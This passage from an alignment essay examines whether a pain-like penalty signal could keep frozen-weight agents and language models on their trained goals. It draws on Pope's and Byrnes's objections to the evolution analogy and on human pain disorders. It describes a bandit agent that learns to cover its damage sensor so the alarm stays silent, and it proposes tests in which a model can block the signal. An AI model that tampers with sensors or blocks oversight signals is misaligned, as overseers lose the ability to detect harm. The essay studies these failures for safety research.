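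The agent may also be able to prevent the alarm. Suppose a third arm does the same as the harmful arm at (0, 3) but also covers the damage sensor. The alarm stays silent, so the agent values this arm at 1.5 and learns to prefer it within a few pulls, even though the true reward is −3 each time. Freezing the weights keeps the agent from changing the penalty it assigns to the alarm, but the agent can still prevent the alarm from sounding.

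Human failures of pain have close counterparts in frozen agents.

| What goes wrong | In people | In a frozen agent |
|---|---|---|
| Damage produces no signal | Nerves deadened by leprosy | A harm that the sensor does not measure |
| The signal does not motivate | Pain asymbolia | The sphere agent, which ignored negative rewards |
| The learner removes the signal | Brand's patients and their switch | An agent that covers its sensor |
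| The signal occurs without damage | Chronic pain | Chen and colleagues' swapped tests, which failed correct programs |

Engineers can avoid the regress by putting part of the mechanism outside the model. For example, an ordinary program could end the run whenever the alarm sounds. This works whatever the model's weights are, as long as the model can't interfere with the program or the sensor. But the program can only stop the learner, not make it pursue anything better, and it covers only harms that someone has built a sensor to detect.

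Enforcement may still be possible despite the regress objection, but a signal inside a frozen model needs the same kind of evidence as the model's other trained behaviour, including tests in which ignoring or blocking the signal would help the model reach its goal. A simple signal has the advantage that it should be easier to test than a complicated objective.

### Disputes about the comparison with evolution

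Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, argues that evolution is a bad guide to AI training. His essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* is mainly about the prediction that AI abilities will jump suddenly and alignment methods will fail to keep up. It also addresses the popular claim that humans were trained for reproduction in one environment, then deployed in another where they use contraception.

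Pope replies that people learn throughout their lives, from rewards and from errors in predicting what they will sense, rather than being trained once and then frozen. A person raised in a modern city and a person raised on the savannah are products of different training runs, so the differences in their behaviour do not show how one trained system behaves when conditions change.

Pope also stresses that brains update far more often than evolution does. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years, while evolution takes a single step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn passes to the next generation through culture, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than evolution. AI developers don't divide their resources so unequally between the two levels. In the bandit experiments, for instance, each episode that training scored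 had only a hundred pulls. He adds that one well-known method of learning to learn used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, and that later researchers got about the same results after removing nearly all of it.

His critics answer that the comparison is meant only to illustrate that selecting for something does not necessarily produce a creature that wants it, which could be true whatever the ratio between the levels. They also expect that selecting directly for behaviour, with no inner reward system, would have led to similar failures. That may be right, but the game agents described earlier are better evidence for it, because researchers know what those agents' training rewarded and could test them afterwards.

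Pope's objection also applies to gwern's proposal. If people never stop training, then pain works partly by continuing to change the brain, which a pain-like input could not do to a frozen model's weights. The human case therefore gives little reason to fear that a frozen model will abandon its training objective, or to expect that a pain-like input would prevent this. The objection does not affect Conclusion A, that the training loss does not correct a frozen model, because that conclusion does not depend on evolution.

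Byrnes rejects the comparison for a different reason. He thinks it assumes that an automated search will do most of the work of designing AGI, as evolution did with the brain, and that the result will then think and learn without further help from the search. He expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, as they have done with nearly every well-known one. Automated search suits things that are complicated but take little compute to run, such as a program that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles. He would compare the human genome with the code that engineers write, and a human lifetime with the training run.

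The meta-reinforcement-learning experiments are a partial counterexample, because nobody wrote the exploration rule that Wang and colleagues' network used. When Byrnes wrote, he thought such research mostly consisted of adjusting a few settings in human-designed algorithms.

Byrnes's alternative would change the regress objection. He imagines engineers writing a separate reward calculator and attaching it to the learning algorithm. Because the calculator is ordinary code, it isn't a disposition that training produced, and it can't misgeneralise the way a trained network can. It could still reward the wrong things, as Ev's drives did. It would also work by changing the learner's weights, so the learner would not be frozen. Byrnes says that his scenario has very difficult inner alignment problems and that he does not know whether it would be safer.

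### Why human brains do not fail more often

Wang and colleagues' 2018 article proposes that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex to run a learning algorithm of its own. An online discussion of the article raised the possibility that what this inner learner pursues could differ from what dopamine rewards. The writer who started the discussion wondered why such a mismatch does not regularly kill people. They mentioned addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder as possible failures of this kind, and anorexia as perhaps the clearest fatal one, but thought that things could be much worse. Brains might therefore contain some mechanism that constrains the inner learner, or the inner learner might not be very powerful.

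Another participant replied that such a failure might not look like a breakdown, because someone with an unusual goal still needs food, money and allies, and so will behave sensibly in most ways. The failure might appear only as a greater variety of human goals than genes can explain. A similar reply compared people with countries. Russia went through a revolution and a civil war, but from outside it remained a state that sought influence and territory.

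These replies weaken the inference from ordinary human competence to a hidden safeguard, because we would expect competence with or without one. The cases of missing pain are better evidence because they resemble an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what fails, as Wang and colleagues did when they removed the reward from their network's input. People who don't feel pain get hurt, which supports a specific role for pain in protecting the body but doesn't reveal a general mechanism for keeping a learner's goals aligned.

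### The case of language models

Gwern, Byrnes and Leike do not demonstrate an enforcement mechanism of this kind in a language model, and the experiments on drift and misleading feedback did not test one. The closest results also fall short. Song and colleagues gave a frozen model numerical rewards that reflected how well it was doing the task in its prompt, but the rewards did not penalise it for leaving that task. Chen and colleagues' models improved because of training that ended before the tests. The stronger system prompts in Arike and colleagues' trading simulation were ordinary instructions, which other text in the context could still outweigh.

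A convincing test would need a model with frozen weights and a penalty signal that appears in the input when the model departs from its assigned goal. The tasks would have to differ from those in training, and the context would have to push the model towards another goal, as the emails did in the trading simulation. Researchers would compare runs with the signal, without it, and with it appearing at random. Because Brand's patients respected the shocks only until they found the switch that turned them off, researchers would also give the model a way to block the signal, such as a tool for editing the model's own records.
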